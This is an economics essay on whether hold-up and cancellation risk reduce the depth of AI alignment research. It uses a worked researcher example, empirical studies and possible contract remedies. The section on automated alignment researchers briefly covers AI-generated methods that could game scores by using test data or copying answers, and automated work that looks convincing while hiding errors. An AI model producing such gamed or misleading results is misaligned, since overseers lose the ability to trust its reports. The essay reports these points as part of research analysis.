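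These experiments are good evidence that people hesitate to invest when someone else will later decide their reward. The investment had no alternative use, and there was no risk that the project would be canceled. But the terms were harsher than Mira's. Half of the 100 kronor didn't cover the cost of 60, and the students refused to invest at all. Mira would only cut back, because half of the specific surplus would still leave her a comfortable profit on her first months of study. Like messages, formal agreements can help. In *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, Hoppe-Fischer and Schmitz (2009) found that option contracts increased investment in an experiment with 490 people.

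A written promise to divide 100 kronor is also very easy to keep. The students who made the promises divided a known sum themselves, within the same session. Mira's organization would have to keep its promise years later, possibly under a new director, and the two sides might honestly disagree about what her skill was worth.

### Dismissal laws and patents

In the United States, an employer can by default dismiss a worker at any time for almost any reason. Since the 1970s, most state courts have recognized some exceptions. The most far-reaching is the good-faith exception, which lets a worker sue an employer who fired her in bad faith. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, a 2012 working paper published as a journal article in 2014, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian used these court decisions to test whether protection from hold-up leads to more innovation.

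Their argument closely resembles Mira's case. An employee puts effort into an innovation that only her employer can use, and her employer can see her effort but can't prove it in court. Effort costs half its square, as learning does in Mira's example. Once the innovation succeeds, the employer can threaten to fire her unless she accepts a smaller share. If a court would punish such a dismissal, the threat is weaker and she has more reason to put in the effort.

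Acharya and colleagues illustrate this with a 2010 lawsuit in which each side held up the other, if both sides' claims were true. Two video game developers, Jason West and Vince Zampella, claimed that Activision had fired them weeks before it was due to pay them royalties on a game with more than $1 billion in sales. Activision countersued, alleging that the two had threatened to halt production of the game to get more control over the series, and had talked to its closest competitor.

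The test relies on states having adopted the good-faith exception at different times. New Hampshire adopted it in 1974, Massachusetts in 1977, California in 1980 and Louisiana in 1998. Thirteen states had adopted it by 1999, though two of them had since dropped it. Suppose that firms in an adopting state go from 100 patents a year to 125, while firms in other states go from 100 to 112. Whatever raised patenting everywhere presumably accounts for 12 of the 25 additional patents, so only the other 13 count as an effect of the law. Acharya and colleagues could repeat this comparison for adoptions in different years, which makes it less likely that an unrelated event in one year explains the result.

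They estimate that the good-faith exception raised the number of patents by 12.2 percent a year and citations to those patents by 18.8 percent. They find no effect before adoption, and the increase began about two years afterwards. It appeared only in industries that innovate a lot. The result holds when they leave out California and Massachusetts, which together produced about a fifth of American patents. Judges made these rules to settle questions of contract and public policy, so they were unlikely to be responding to a rise in patenting.

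The penalties were large enough to change how employers behave. Acharya and colleagues cite a study of California trials from 1980 to 1986 in which workers won 68 percent of cases and received $650,000 on average, compared with an average salary of about $36,000.

Thirteen states are still a small number of cases, and a staggered comparison can also distort the estimate. It compares later adopters partly with states that adopted the exception earlier. If the law's effect keeps growing for years, patenting in those states is still rising because of it.

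*Labor Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2013) extended the test to the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany between 1970 and 2002, using an index of how strongly each country's law restricts dismissal. A 1987 British change that added procedural hurdles to firing raised annual patents by an estimated 1.3 percent and citations by 1.6 percent. These effects are much smaller than the American estimate, but procedural hurdles also deter firing much less than an award of 18 years' salary.

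The international study uses individual inventors as a control group. They have no employer who could hold them up, so a dismissal law shouldn't affect them, but other national changes, such as a new patent policy or an economic boom, probably would. When Acharya and colleagues subtracted individual inventors' patents from those of firms, the effect of dismissal laws remained. Laws on strikes and employee representation had no consistent effect, which suggests that protection from dismissal matters more for innovation than workers' general power does.

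But patent counts can rise without anyone becoming more skilled. People may work longer hours with the skills they already have, firms that find it harder to fire may hire more carefully, and companies may patent discoveries they would previously have kept secret. In Acharya and colleagues' model, the firm also chooses between a routine project and an innovative one, so an increase in patents could come from that choice. They divide patents by the number of employees and by research spending to get closer to individual effort, but these measures are still based on patent counts. The two-year delay seems short for people to acquire deep new expertise, turn it into inventions and apply for patents, though it may be long enough for some.

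The growth in new companies also complicates an explanation based on specific skill. States that adopted the good-faith exception saw 12.4 percent more new establishments from start-up firms. Acharya and colleagues argue that protected employees try harder in general, and that some of their ideas turn out to be useful outside the company. That is plausible, but it means some of the extra effort produced knowledge that people could take elsewhere. If Mira responded the same way, better protection would increase her general skill as well as her depth.

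MacLeod and Nakavachara (2007), cited by Acharya and colleagues, found that laws against wrongful discharge increased employment in industries where workers and firms have to invest heavily in each other, and reduced it in other industries. We would expect this if the laws made such investments safer. However, the study measured employment, which can rise without workers learning more.

The American law mainly addresses hold-up, one of the two problems in Mira's example. The good-faith exception might help her if her organization fired her a week before a large bonus was due, but probably not if it closed her agenda because it honestly preferred another use for the computers. The evidence is therefore mostly about her share β, and we can learn little from it about the chance *s* that the agenda continues. The exception would protect even her share only partly, because an employer that may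 not fire her in bad faith can still reassign her computing time to someone else.

Stricter dismissal laws might in principle discourage ambitious research. The economist Gilles Saint-Paul, whom Acharya and colleagues cite, argued that employment protection could push countries toward safer products and small improvements to existing ones. The British change, which made it harder to dismiss people, increased the spread of citations between patents by an estimated 2.2 percent. This suggests that firms took slightly more risks in their research, but the difference is too small to settle the argument.

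### Stem-cell research under a court order

Scientists rarely agree to experiments that threaten their funding at random, but courts and governments sometimes create similar conditions. Human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body, take skill to grow, and research on them has long been politically contested in the United States. In August 2010, a federal judge in Washington blocked the rules under which the government funded this research. *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* recounts that the ruling stopped new funding and raised the possibility of a complete ban. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the government's appeal, so it was unclear how long the funding would last.

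Aaron Levine, a public policy researcher at Georgia Tech, surveyed 370 American stem-cell scientists that November, according to Georgia Tech's *Levine on Conduct of Stem Cell Research* (2011). California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 of them (about 14 percent) were delaying plans for research on embryonic stem cells, 34 (about 9 percent) were moving away from such research, and 44 (about 12 percent) said that uncertainty was impeding it. The groups may overlap, so these figures can't be added to get the total number affected.

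More scientists delayed their plans than abandoned them. Waiting was sensible because a court would soon answer the question, just as Mira gains by waiting when news about her agenda will arrive without her help. A scientist who resumes after six months has lost some time but little skill, while one who moves to another kind of cell has probably given up part of what she knows for good.

In *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011), Levine also found effects on scientists who didn't work with embryonic cells. A narrow definition of the threatened agenda would miss these effects. These scientists may have had collaborators who did work with embryonic cells, or may have feared that the courts would turn to their own work next. The closure of a neighboring agenda could affect Mira similarly if she relied on its software.

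This was cancellation risk without hold-up. The judge wasn't trying to get the scientists to work for less, and would have gained nothing if they had agreed to. The 34 scientists who were moving away may have been right to do so, just as Mira is right to learn somewhat less when her agenda may not survive. The uncertainty caused the loss, and a better employment contract would not have prevented it.

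The numbers are also limited because the scientists were describing their intentions three months after an alarming ruling, and people angry about a policy may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Without a similar group whose funding was safe, we can't tell how many would have changed direction anyway. But the sample includes people who had never planned to use embryonic cells, so the share of affected scientists was presumably higher among those who had planned to.

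The survey also omits the people Mira most resembles. It reached scientists who had already spent years training and working on stem cells, but not doctoral students who saw the headlines and chose a different subject. Someone starting her training can avoid an insecure field more easily than someone who has already spent ten years in it, so a survey of established scientists could understate how much insecurity reduces specialization.

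### What nobody has measured

The experiments give good reason to believe that people invest less when they expect to collect less of the return. The evidence on dismissal laws suggests that this happens in real companies, and the stem-cell survey suggests that scientists notice threats to their field and change their plans. But the argument about Mira is that she will know less, and none of these studies tested what people knew. Ahlquist and Ansell recorded a decision to invest, Corgnet and colleagues counted finished tables, and Acharya and colleagues counted patents.

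None of them varied both the security of the work and the worker's share of its value. This matters because the two interact. With the earlier figures, Mira would study for this many months:

| Chance that the agenda continues | She bargains and gets half of the specific surplus | She is sure of the whole specific surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Certain | 6.5 | 10 |

Making the agenda secure adds 1.4 months if the researcher still has to bargain over her share, and settling her share adds 2.1 months if the agenda is still insecure. Doing both adds 4.9 months, considerably more than the sum of 3.5. If cancellation were the only thing holding people back, those whose share was settled (second column) would learn no more than those who still had to bargain (first column).

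An experimenter could test this by teaching people an invented skill, such as a made-up programming language that takes 20 hours to learn well. Participants would know in advance how likely they were to be paid for using it, and whether their share of the earnings was fixed or left to a later negotiation. They would divide their time between the invented language and an ordinary one that they could use in either case. At the end, they would all take an exam, but their negotiating partners wouldn't see the results, just as Mira's employer can't verify the depth of her skills.

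The experiment would need all four groups because risk-averse participants might hardly respond to a guaranteed share while the work remained insecure. When Mira was risk-averse in the earlier example, receiving the whole specific surplus barely changed her study time. A researcher who tested only that change would conclude that hold-up didn't matter, although the same change would add three and a half months of study in a secure agenda.

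## Whether alignment research loses depth

Students, inventors and stem-cell scientists respond to insecurity in ways that mostly fit Mira's formula. The conclusion that alignment research is shallower than it should be needs six premises:

1. Organizations and funders stop alignment agendas often enough to matter.
2. Agenda-specific skills in alignment have a low outside share.
3. Researchers themselves bear the loss when those skills lose value.
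4. Researchers foresee the loss and learn less because of it.
5. The field as a whole therefore has less depth.
6. The missing depth would have been worth what it cost.

The argument about cancellation depends on all six, but the one about hold-up holds without the first, because an organization can bargain hard over an agenda it never stops.

### What researchers stand to lose

The available counts put the share of agendas that stop each year between 3 and 37 percent, which neither supports nor refutes the first premise. The counts may also miss slow declines. Arb Research lists 17 outputs in 2025 from a new agenda, emergent misalignment, which studies how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in general. Some of the people and computing time used for that work presumably came from older agendas, which can shrink without anyone deciding to end them. If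 Mira's team goes from six people to one, she may lose almost as much as if the organization had closed the team.

The outside share seems low in only a small part of the field. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent people work on iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behavior by optimizing its outputs. Most large AI companies do this kind of training, so the skill should be easy to take elsewhere. About three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, whose specialized mathematics has few other uses.

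Many people stay in AI safety, but that doesn't show their skills are portable. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, reports in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, gives a similar preliminary figure. A researcher who moves from agent foundations to capability evaluation counts as staying in the field, even if she never uses her earlier skills again.

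Changing fields can also hurt researchers for reasons unrelated to the depth of their expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programs penalize applicants from another discipline, even though these applicants have had little time to build expertise they could lose. Those who enroll are also less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. If Mira would lose 5 units by leaving her agenda, however much she had studied, she might hesitate to join it. But once she had joined, that fixed loss would not change the value of a sixth month of study.

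A researcher's share of the loss depends on who employs her. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved to new problems at the same company. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of former participants, found that 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers have no employer to reassign them, so when a grant ends they lose their income as well as the use of their skills.

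Strong demand for engineers should soften that loss. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so many researchers could earn far more by leaving. But Mira would have most of that fallback whether or not she studied her agenda for another month. Strong demand also raises the value of the engineering skill she forgoes each month she studies it. If engineering skill became worth a quarter more, and her agenda still had a 60 percent chance of continuing, she would study it for 4.1 months instead of 5.1. The best depth for her and the organization together would also fall, from 7.2 months to 5.8. High pay for engineers can therefore make alignment research shallower even without hold-up. It may have the opposite effect on a researcher who dislikes risk, because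 a good fallback makes specializing less risky.

### Whether they respond

The most direct testimony that researchers look ahead comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people took on. Someone who expected the company to block a paper would wonder, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" A blocked paper would also weaken Mira's outside offers.

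However, the testimony comes from one anonymous person and concerns the choice of projects. A researcher who avoids a project she can't publish may study another just as deeply. The experiments on unemployment insurance and hold-up give broader evidence, but their subjects weren't choosing a research career.

Many alignment researchers may also be too new to expect a loss. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year. If the number of researchers has grown at that rate, at least 60 percent of them arrived in the past five years, and many have probably never worked on an agenda that ended. They can still learn about DeepMind's and MIRI's decisions from reading or from a mentor.

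People who choose alignment for its mission may care less about their private returns. Transformer quotes a paper on research into scheming AI systems, which describes most AI safety researchers as motivated by genuine concern about powerful AI. This is an impression, since the paper doesn't appear to have measured motives. If it is right, hold-up matters less, but the risk of cancellation still reduces depth. Even if Mira valued the organization's gains as highly as her own, a 60 percent chance of continuing would lead her to study for 7.2 months instead of ten, because unused knowledge doesn't help the mission either. A field of people like her could therefore look shallow and insecure even if they were all making the right choice.

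A love of the puzzles doesn't close the gap that hold-up leaves, because it raises the best depth too.

### From individual researchers to the field

An agenda's members may be deeply skilled even though hold-up is doing harm, if mostly people who love the agenda join it. Suppose a researcher gives up 20 units by joining, perhaps because she leaves a better-paid job. Mira would gain only about 13 units from the 5.1 months of study she would choose, so she stays out. Her skill would have been worth about 23.7 units to her and the organization together, which is more than the 20 she would have given up.

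Another researcher enjoys the mathematics, and each month of it is worth an extra 1.3 units to her. She would study for 6.4 months and gain about 20.5 units, just enough to make joining worthwhile. A survey of the agenda's members would include only people who study for more than six months. Someone reading it might conclude that hold-up does no harm, because it would leave out Mira, who works elsewhere.

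Growth can also hide a loss of depth. If the number of researchers rises by 20 percent in a year, the field's total depth increases unless average depth falls by a sixth or more. A falling average wouldn't prove much either, because beginners lower the average in a fast-growing field.

Researchers who invest less in one agenda's skills may still learn things that are useful to the field. If Mira spends her extra months on engineering, she may later use that skill to build better tests of dangerous capabilities. The fifth premise is most convincing for small agendas whose skills have few other uses. If one of three specialists never joins, the agenda has a third fewer people than it would have had, and growth in iterative alignment doesn't replace what that person would have known.

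### Depth in a fast-moving field

The best evidence suggests that deep knowledge of a field is a good investment even when the field changes every few months. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) studies how the collapse of the Soviet Union affected mathematicians elsewhere. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in secret, and they were much further ahead in some subfields than in others. When their results became available, subfields such as integral equations and Fourier analysis suddenly gained a lot of new material, while others changed much less.

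Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, leaving out Soviet authors. They called someone a specialist if all her papers in the 1980s belonged to the same one of 33 subfields, and a generalist if her papers were among the most widely spread across subfields. To measure output, they counted each paper as one plus the number of citations it later received.

After the Soviet collapse, specialists in the slower subfields produced about 22 percent less than generalists there, relative to their earlier records. The change in specialists' output relative to generalists' was 83 percent more favorable in the faster subfields, which means that specialists there gained about 43 percent on generalists. The pattern also held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition from newcomers for jobs probably doesn't explain it.

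Most of that gain came from generalists doing worse. Compared with their counterparts in the slower subfields, generalists in the faster ones produced 37 percent less, while specialists produced only 16 percent more. Some of the generalists' loss probably came from specialists outcompeting them for collaborators and attention. For a whole field, the benefit of depth is closer to the 16 percent than to the 43 percent, because a field gains nothing when one member takes another's collaborators.

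The mathematicians had also specialized before anyone knew what new results would come. Their later success shows that depth can be valuable when such results arrive, but Mira has to decide how much to learn before she knows whether her agenda will be the one that benefits.

The kind of change matters more than its speed. Soviet theorems added to what specialists already knew. Teodoridis and colleagues do not extend their claim to scientific revolutions, in which a discovery such as Einstein's undermines a field's foundations and specialists may have no advantage. Both kinds of change happen in alignment. A newly released open model gives an interpretability specialist more to study. But high-actuation spaces, another agenda in Arb Research's list, starts from the concern that future AI systems may run on a different kind of computation, to which probes and similar methods would not transfer.

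Expertise can also make a simpler method harder to see. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, in which people solved five water-jug problems with the same laborious method. They then got problems that also had a much easier solution. None of them found the easier solution, compared with more than 60 percent of people Luchins had warned to be careful. An autoencoder specialist might overlook a linear probe in the same way, although DeepMind's own autoencoder researchers compared the two methods and reported the result.

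Deep knowledge may be worth more to the world than to Mira and her organization. When she publishes a method, researchers at other organizations can use it without paying either of them. Suppose each month of her depth is worth 2 units to these outsiders if the agenda continues. With a 60 percent chance of continuation, the best depth for everyone rises from 7.2 months to 8.4, and the loss from her stopping at 5.1 rises from 2.2 units to about 5.4. The benefit to outsiders is a good reason to think alignment has too little depth. It only partly supports the argument about hold-up, because Mira would still stop at 7.2 months if she received the whole specific surplus.

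### Other reasons for shallow work

Some academics already find parts of the field shallow. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. Even if they are right, job insecurity is only one possible cause.

Another possible cause is the expectation that very capable AI will arrive within a few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects this within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. The same belief reduces the value of slow study. If Mira expects to use her skills for two years instead of four, a month spent studying either the agenda or engineering loses about half its value. She would learn less of both and spend more of the year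 producing results. Hold-up would instead lead her to move study time from the agenda to engineering.

The two explanations can overlap, because a forecast can also reach researchers as a threat to their jobs, as it did at MIRI.

Fellowships limit depth more directly. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a ten-week program, which is shorter than the three months Mira would study even if she received none of the specific surplus. But about three quarters of the participants in MATS's 12-week program continue for another 6 to 12 months, and the total of about 9 to 15 months gives them time to learn an agenda deeply. Others may start again elsewhere, since more than 10 percent of the alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* took another fellowship afterwards. A funder may also keep its first offer short to see how well someone works before paying for a longer stay, which makes the short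 fellowship a form of insecure funding.

Fast, informal publishing can make work look shallower than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Many alignment researchers post results online first, some on the community forum LessWrong. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they avoided traditional venues, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. People writing for colleagues leave out a lot of explanation, so a thin post may come from someone with years of expertise, and readers outside the group can't easily tell.

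### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems may also be taking over work that once required researchers to have specialized skills. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of five automated researchers. Each team worked on one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

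An automated researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the process repeated for up to 48 hours. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged over several tests. The averaging gave a method no credit unless it improved the result on every test. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, used test data, or copied answers from a stronger model.

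Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares automated methods for seven of the alignment failures with methods proposed by 28 people, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the automated runs closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the methods of six human researchers.

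Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favors lucky results. They add that frontier laboratories may employ stronger researchers with more time and better resources. They see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, AI systems find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

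Another of their results is more worrying for specialists. The 30 automated runs that were given a human idea to start from did about as well as the 30 that chose their own direction. The human ideas came from people who had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Where an AI system can make 150 cheap attempts and score each one, a specialist's sense of where to begin may not help much.

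Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important tasks are hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. People need to know a subject well to find subtle mistakes in it. Human researchers had a fairer chance in an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, in which two people spent seven days improving existing methods. Claude still did better, but the results "vanished in production," according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

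AI systems also remain weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher and 50 percent for a coin toss. The estimate for each model could be off by about 10 points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

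Automation could make Mira study her agenda more or less, depending on which of her skills it replaces. If it halved the value of her agenda skill, she would study for about 2.6 months instead of 5.1, and the best depth would fall from 7.2 to 3.6. If it instead reduced the value of engineering by a fifth, she would study for 6.4 months, and the best depth would rise to 9. Much of what the automated researchers did was engineering, so specialists in hard-to-supervise problems may now have more reason to study deeply.

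### Measuring depth

None of these explanations can be tested without a measure of depth. One option is the index that Teodoridis and colleagues used for breadth. For each subject, take the fraction of a researcher's papers that belong to it and square that fraction. Add up the squares, take the square root, and subtract it from one. Someone whose papers all concern one subject scores 0. Someone with six papers on autoencoders and two on evaluation scores

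1 − √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.21.

Arb Research's roughly 70 agendas could serve as the subjects, but its categories change every year, so someone would have to sort all the papers by a single list. The index also measures how concentrated a researcher's work is, not how much they know. A beginner with one paper scores 0, as does someone who has published only superficial posts on one topic. Teodoridis and colleagues dealt with beginners by requiring at least four papers, but that rule would exclude many researchers in a young field.

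A test would measure depth better. Specialists from several organizations could plant errors in a proof or an autoencoder experiment and see which researchers find them. They could also ask researchers to predict the results of unpublished experiments. The graders would first need to work out their disagreements. When Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss proposals in pairs and kept only the judgments they felt strongly about, estimated agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent.

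### Telling the explanations apart

A funder could use a lottery to study whether secure funding encourages researchers to invest in agenda-specific skills. It could choose a group of equally qualified researchers, guarantee three years of funding to a random half, and give everyone such a test before the lottery and a year later. The test should cover engineering as well as the agenda, because researchers who no longer have to write grant applications have more time to study everything. A rise in agenda knowledge alone would therefore be stronger evidence of the effect than a rise in both.

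A funding guarantee mainly tests how researchers respond to cancellation risk, because the organization can still bargain over pay, computing time and credit. Isolating the effect of hold-up requires a researcher's share to change while her agenda's chance of continuing stays the same. This could happen if a second employer started hiring for the same skills but would drop the agenda whenever the first did, as in one of Mira's earlier cases.

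| Explanation | Likely effect of a funding guarantee | A more specific sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | A rise in agenda study, but still short of the best depth | Agenda study rises when a rival employer appears, even if the agenda is no safer |
| Cancellation risk | A rise in agenda study | A rival employer matters only if it would outlast the current one |
| Short AI timelines | Little change | Study of the agenda and of engineering both fall when a researcher's forecast shortens |
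| Short fellowships | Little change unless the guarantee adds time | Knowledge rises when a program gets longer, even if later jobs are no safer |
| Fast publishing | Little change | Authors of thin posts do well on a test |
| Automation | Little change | People stop studying tasks that AI systems can score and repeat, even in secure jobs |

Researchers who know a funder is watching might study harder for the test, and those who lose the lottery might become discouraged. A comparison group from another agenda would help detect both effects.

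The experiment would also need many participants. In Mira's example, a guarantee raises study time by 1.4 months. If study time has a standard deviation of about 3 months across researchers, an experiment that measures each person only once would need about 72 researchers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the same people before and after the guarantee should reduce that number. Even so, sparse coding has only 50 to 100 full-time researchers, so a funder would have to combine several agendas. The smallest agendas, where the loss of depth is probably most serious, would contribute the fewest people.

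## Contracts and payments that could protect specialized skills

An organization that hires Mira can't write a contract for 7.2 months of depth, because no court could check whether she had reached it. It can change what she collects from her skill while the agenda runs or after it ends, or what she gives up to study. As before, a month of depth is worth 10 units inside the agenda and 3 elsewhere, the agenda has a 60 percent chance of continuing, and she gets half of the specific surplus. She expects to collect 5.1 units for each month of depth, so she stops at 5.1 months. To get her to 7.2 months, a remedy has to make up the missing 2.1 units for each month of depth, and some payments that sound protective don't make up any of it.

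### Severance

Suppose the organization promises Mira 15 units of severance if it closes the agenda. With a 40 percent chance of closure, the promise adds 6 units to her expected income however long she studies. A sixth month of study would still bring her 5.1 units and cost her 5.5, so she still stops at 5.1 months.

Severance can have an indirect effect by making closure more expensive. In the earlier example, the organization closed a promising agenda when it had other work worth 32 units, because its half of the specific surplus was only about 17.9. If closing also costs 15 units in severance, the other work brings it only 17, and it keeps the agenda. The chance of continuing rises to 0.8, and Mira studies for

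10[0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7] = 5.8 months.

A guarantee to continue promising work has the same effect. It also raises the best depth from 7.2 months to 8.6, which leaves the researcher further below it. She and the organization still gain about 2.9 units in total after giving up the chance of the other work.

A fixed payment also helps if Mira dislikes risk. With the risk aversion assumed earlier, she studies for about 4.4 months. Severance of 17.9 units would give her the same pay whether or not the agenda survived, which would bring her study time back up to 5.1 months, but no higher.

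The contract has to define the end of an agenda in terms a court can check. Otherwise, an organization whose method has failed could avoid the payment by keeping the agenda open in name only, with one researcher and almost no computing time. The contract might define the agenda as ended once Mira's computing allocation has stayed below a stated level for three months.

A court may also have to decide who ended the job. Kessler and Lülfesmann point out, in discussing penalties for workers who quit, that an outsider may be unable to tell a resignation from a dismissal. An organization could make Mira's work unpleasant until she resigned. If the organization owed her the 15 units no matter who ended the job, there would be no dispute over who ended it, but she would have a reason to quit.

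### Compensation for lost skill

To affect how long Mira studies, a payment has to grow with her depth. She collects 6.5 units per month of depth if the agenda continues and 3 if it ends. If the organization made up the difference of 3.5 units, she would study for

0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × (3 + 3.5) = 6.5 months.

The joint loss would fall from 2.2 units to about 0.2. But now suppose she also kept the whole specific surplus while the agenda ran, and the organization compensated her for losing all of it. She would study for

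0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (3 + 7) = 10 months.

That is 2.8 months too many. The joint gain would be 22 units, less than the 23.7 Mira and the organization get with no protection. She would be giving up useful engineering for agenda skill that has a 40 percent chance of losing most of its value, and she would ignore that chance because the organization would cover the loss.

Lawyers and economists have long known about this kind of overinvestment. The usual remedy for breach of contract is expectation damages, which leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had performed. If a farmer fails to deliver wheat, for example, the buyer collects the difference between the market price and the agreed price. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, recount that Steven Shavell and William Rogerson found this remedy too generous to people who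 invest, because it pays them even for investments that turn out to be useless.

Edlin and Reichelstein's own contribution was to use this error to offset hold-up. They call what an investor loses in bargaining a "holdup tax" and what she gains from overcompensation a "breach subsidy." Mira's tax is 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 units per month of depth. Compensation of 3.5 units gives her a subsidy of 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4. If compensation were 5.25 units, the subsidy would equal the tax, and she would study for exactly 7.2 months, as long as the payment didn't change how often the organization closed agendas.

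A court still couldn't award 5.25 units per month without measuring her depth. Edlin and Reichelstein found a way around this problem for suppliers. The buyer and the supplier agree on a quantity and a price before the supplier invests in cheaper production. If the buyer later wants more, they bargain over the extra units, and the supplier pays the holdup tax on those. If the buyer wants less, the supplier can still insist on the full quantity, so she earns something from her investment even on units the buyer doesn't want, and the right quantity balances these two effects.

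For Mira, that quantity would be 60 percent of the work the agenda needs if it continues. Each month of depth would bring her its outside value of 3 units, plus the full specific surplus on the work she had under contract and half on the rest. If the agenda ended, she could sell her right to the contracted work back to the organization, at a price that reflected half of the surplus on it:

3 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3.5) + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3.5) = 7.2 months.

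The same 60 percent works whatever her bargaining share is, but only if a court will order both sides to do what they promised, a remedy called specific performance. For this, the court needs to observe only delivery and payment. To award damages instead, it would have to estimate her costs.

However, the supplier in this model invests to lower her own costs. The contract could suit Mira if she were an independent researcher who sold three years of agenda work for a fixed price and finished sooner because she knew the field. It wouldn't suit an employee whose deeper knowledge makes her work better but no faster, because she would earn the same for shallow work.

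Compensation also makes the organization count Mira's loss when it decides whether to close the agenda. After 6.5 months of study, closing would cost it 22.75 units in compensation. Other work worth 32 units would then leave it 9.25, much less than its half of the specific surplus, so it would continue the agenda.

The parties would also have to agree on whether the organization owes Mira compensation when the research itself has failed. If she receives it only when the organization closes a promising agenda, the organization stops closing such agendas, and she studies for 5.8 months, as she would under the guarantee. But a judge would then have to decide whether unfinished research had been promising.

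### Sharing the cost of learning

The organization could instead pay part of what studying costs Mira. If it bears a fraction *k* of the cost, she stops when (1 − *k*)*x* = 5.1. She therefore studies for 7.2 months if

1 − *k* = 5.1/7.2 = 0.71,

which means that the organization bears about 29 percent. The full cost of 7.2 months is 25.9 units of engineering skill, so it would pay her about 7.6.

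It would lose money by doing this without getting anything in return. Its expected share of the surplus would rise from 10.7 units to 15.1, but it would keep only 7.6 after paying its part of the cost. Mira's gain would rise from 13.0 units to 18.4, so both would be better off if she accepted a starting salary between 3.2 and 5.3 units lower.

This resembles the sharing that Becker recommended. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, describes a later refinement by Masanori Hashimoto, in which a worker and a firm need a sharing rule only because each learns things about the job that the other can't see, such as how much the worker has come to dislike it. With this private information, even the best rule leads to some resignations and layoffs that leave the two worse off in total. Macleod and Malcomson (1993), in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*,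 also use incomplete contracts to explain why firms sometimes pay for specific investments that seem to benefit their employees.

The 29 percent figure holds only if someone can verify depth. If the organization pays Mira for hours she records as agenda study, she can spend some of them on engineering. It can more easily pay for learning that produces receipts, such as a month's visit to one of the few people who know the field. The receipts show that she went, but not what she learned.

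An organization that pays for Mira's learning will also worry that she may leave. Kessler and Lülfesmann mention that the German revenue service charged trainees about 25,000 marks if they quit within five years of finishing its program. Courts often won't enforce such penalties, and Kessler and Lülfesmann suggest that vested stock, which an employee earns by staying for a set time, may also discourage quitting. But if Mira forfeits her unvested shares even when the organization closes her agenda, she loses them because of a decision she didn't make. The contract could instead give her those shares immediately when that happens.

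### Promotion and up-or-out rules

Promotion avoids the problem of verifying depth, because anyone can check a job title and a salary. In *The Role of Promotion in Inducing Specific Human Capital Acquisition*, Prendergast (1993) starts from the problem that a worker won't learn a specific skill unless her employer promises to pay for it, but an employer who has promised can save money by claiming that she hasn't learned it. Prendergast assumes that the employer can commit to a wage for each job. The employer then has no reason to deny her skill if it needs a skilled person in the better-paid job.

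Consider a post as leader of Mira's agenda that pays 16 units more than her present job. A month of depth is worth 10 units in that post but only 6 in her present one, because a leader's judgment affects everyone's experiments. The leader also has to give up research of her own worth 12.8 units. Promoting Mira benefits the organization if

(10 − 6)*x* ≥ 16 + 12.8, or *x* ≥ 7.2 months.

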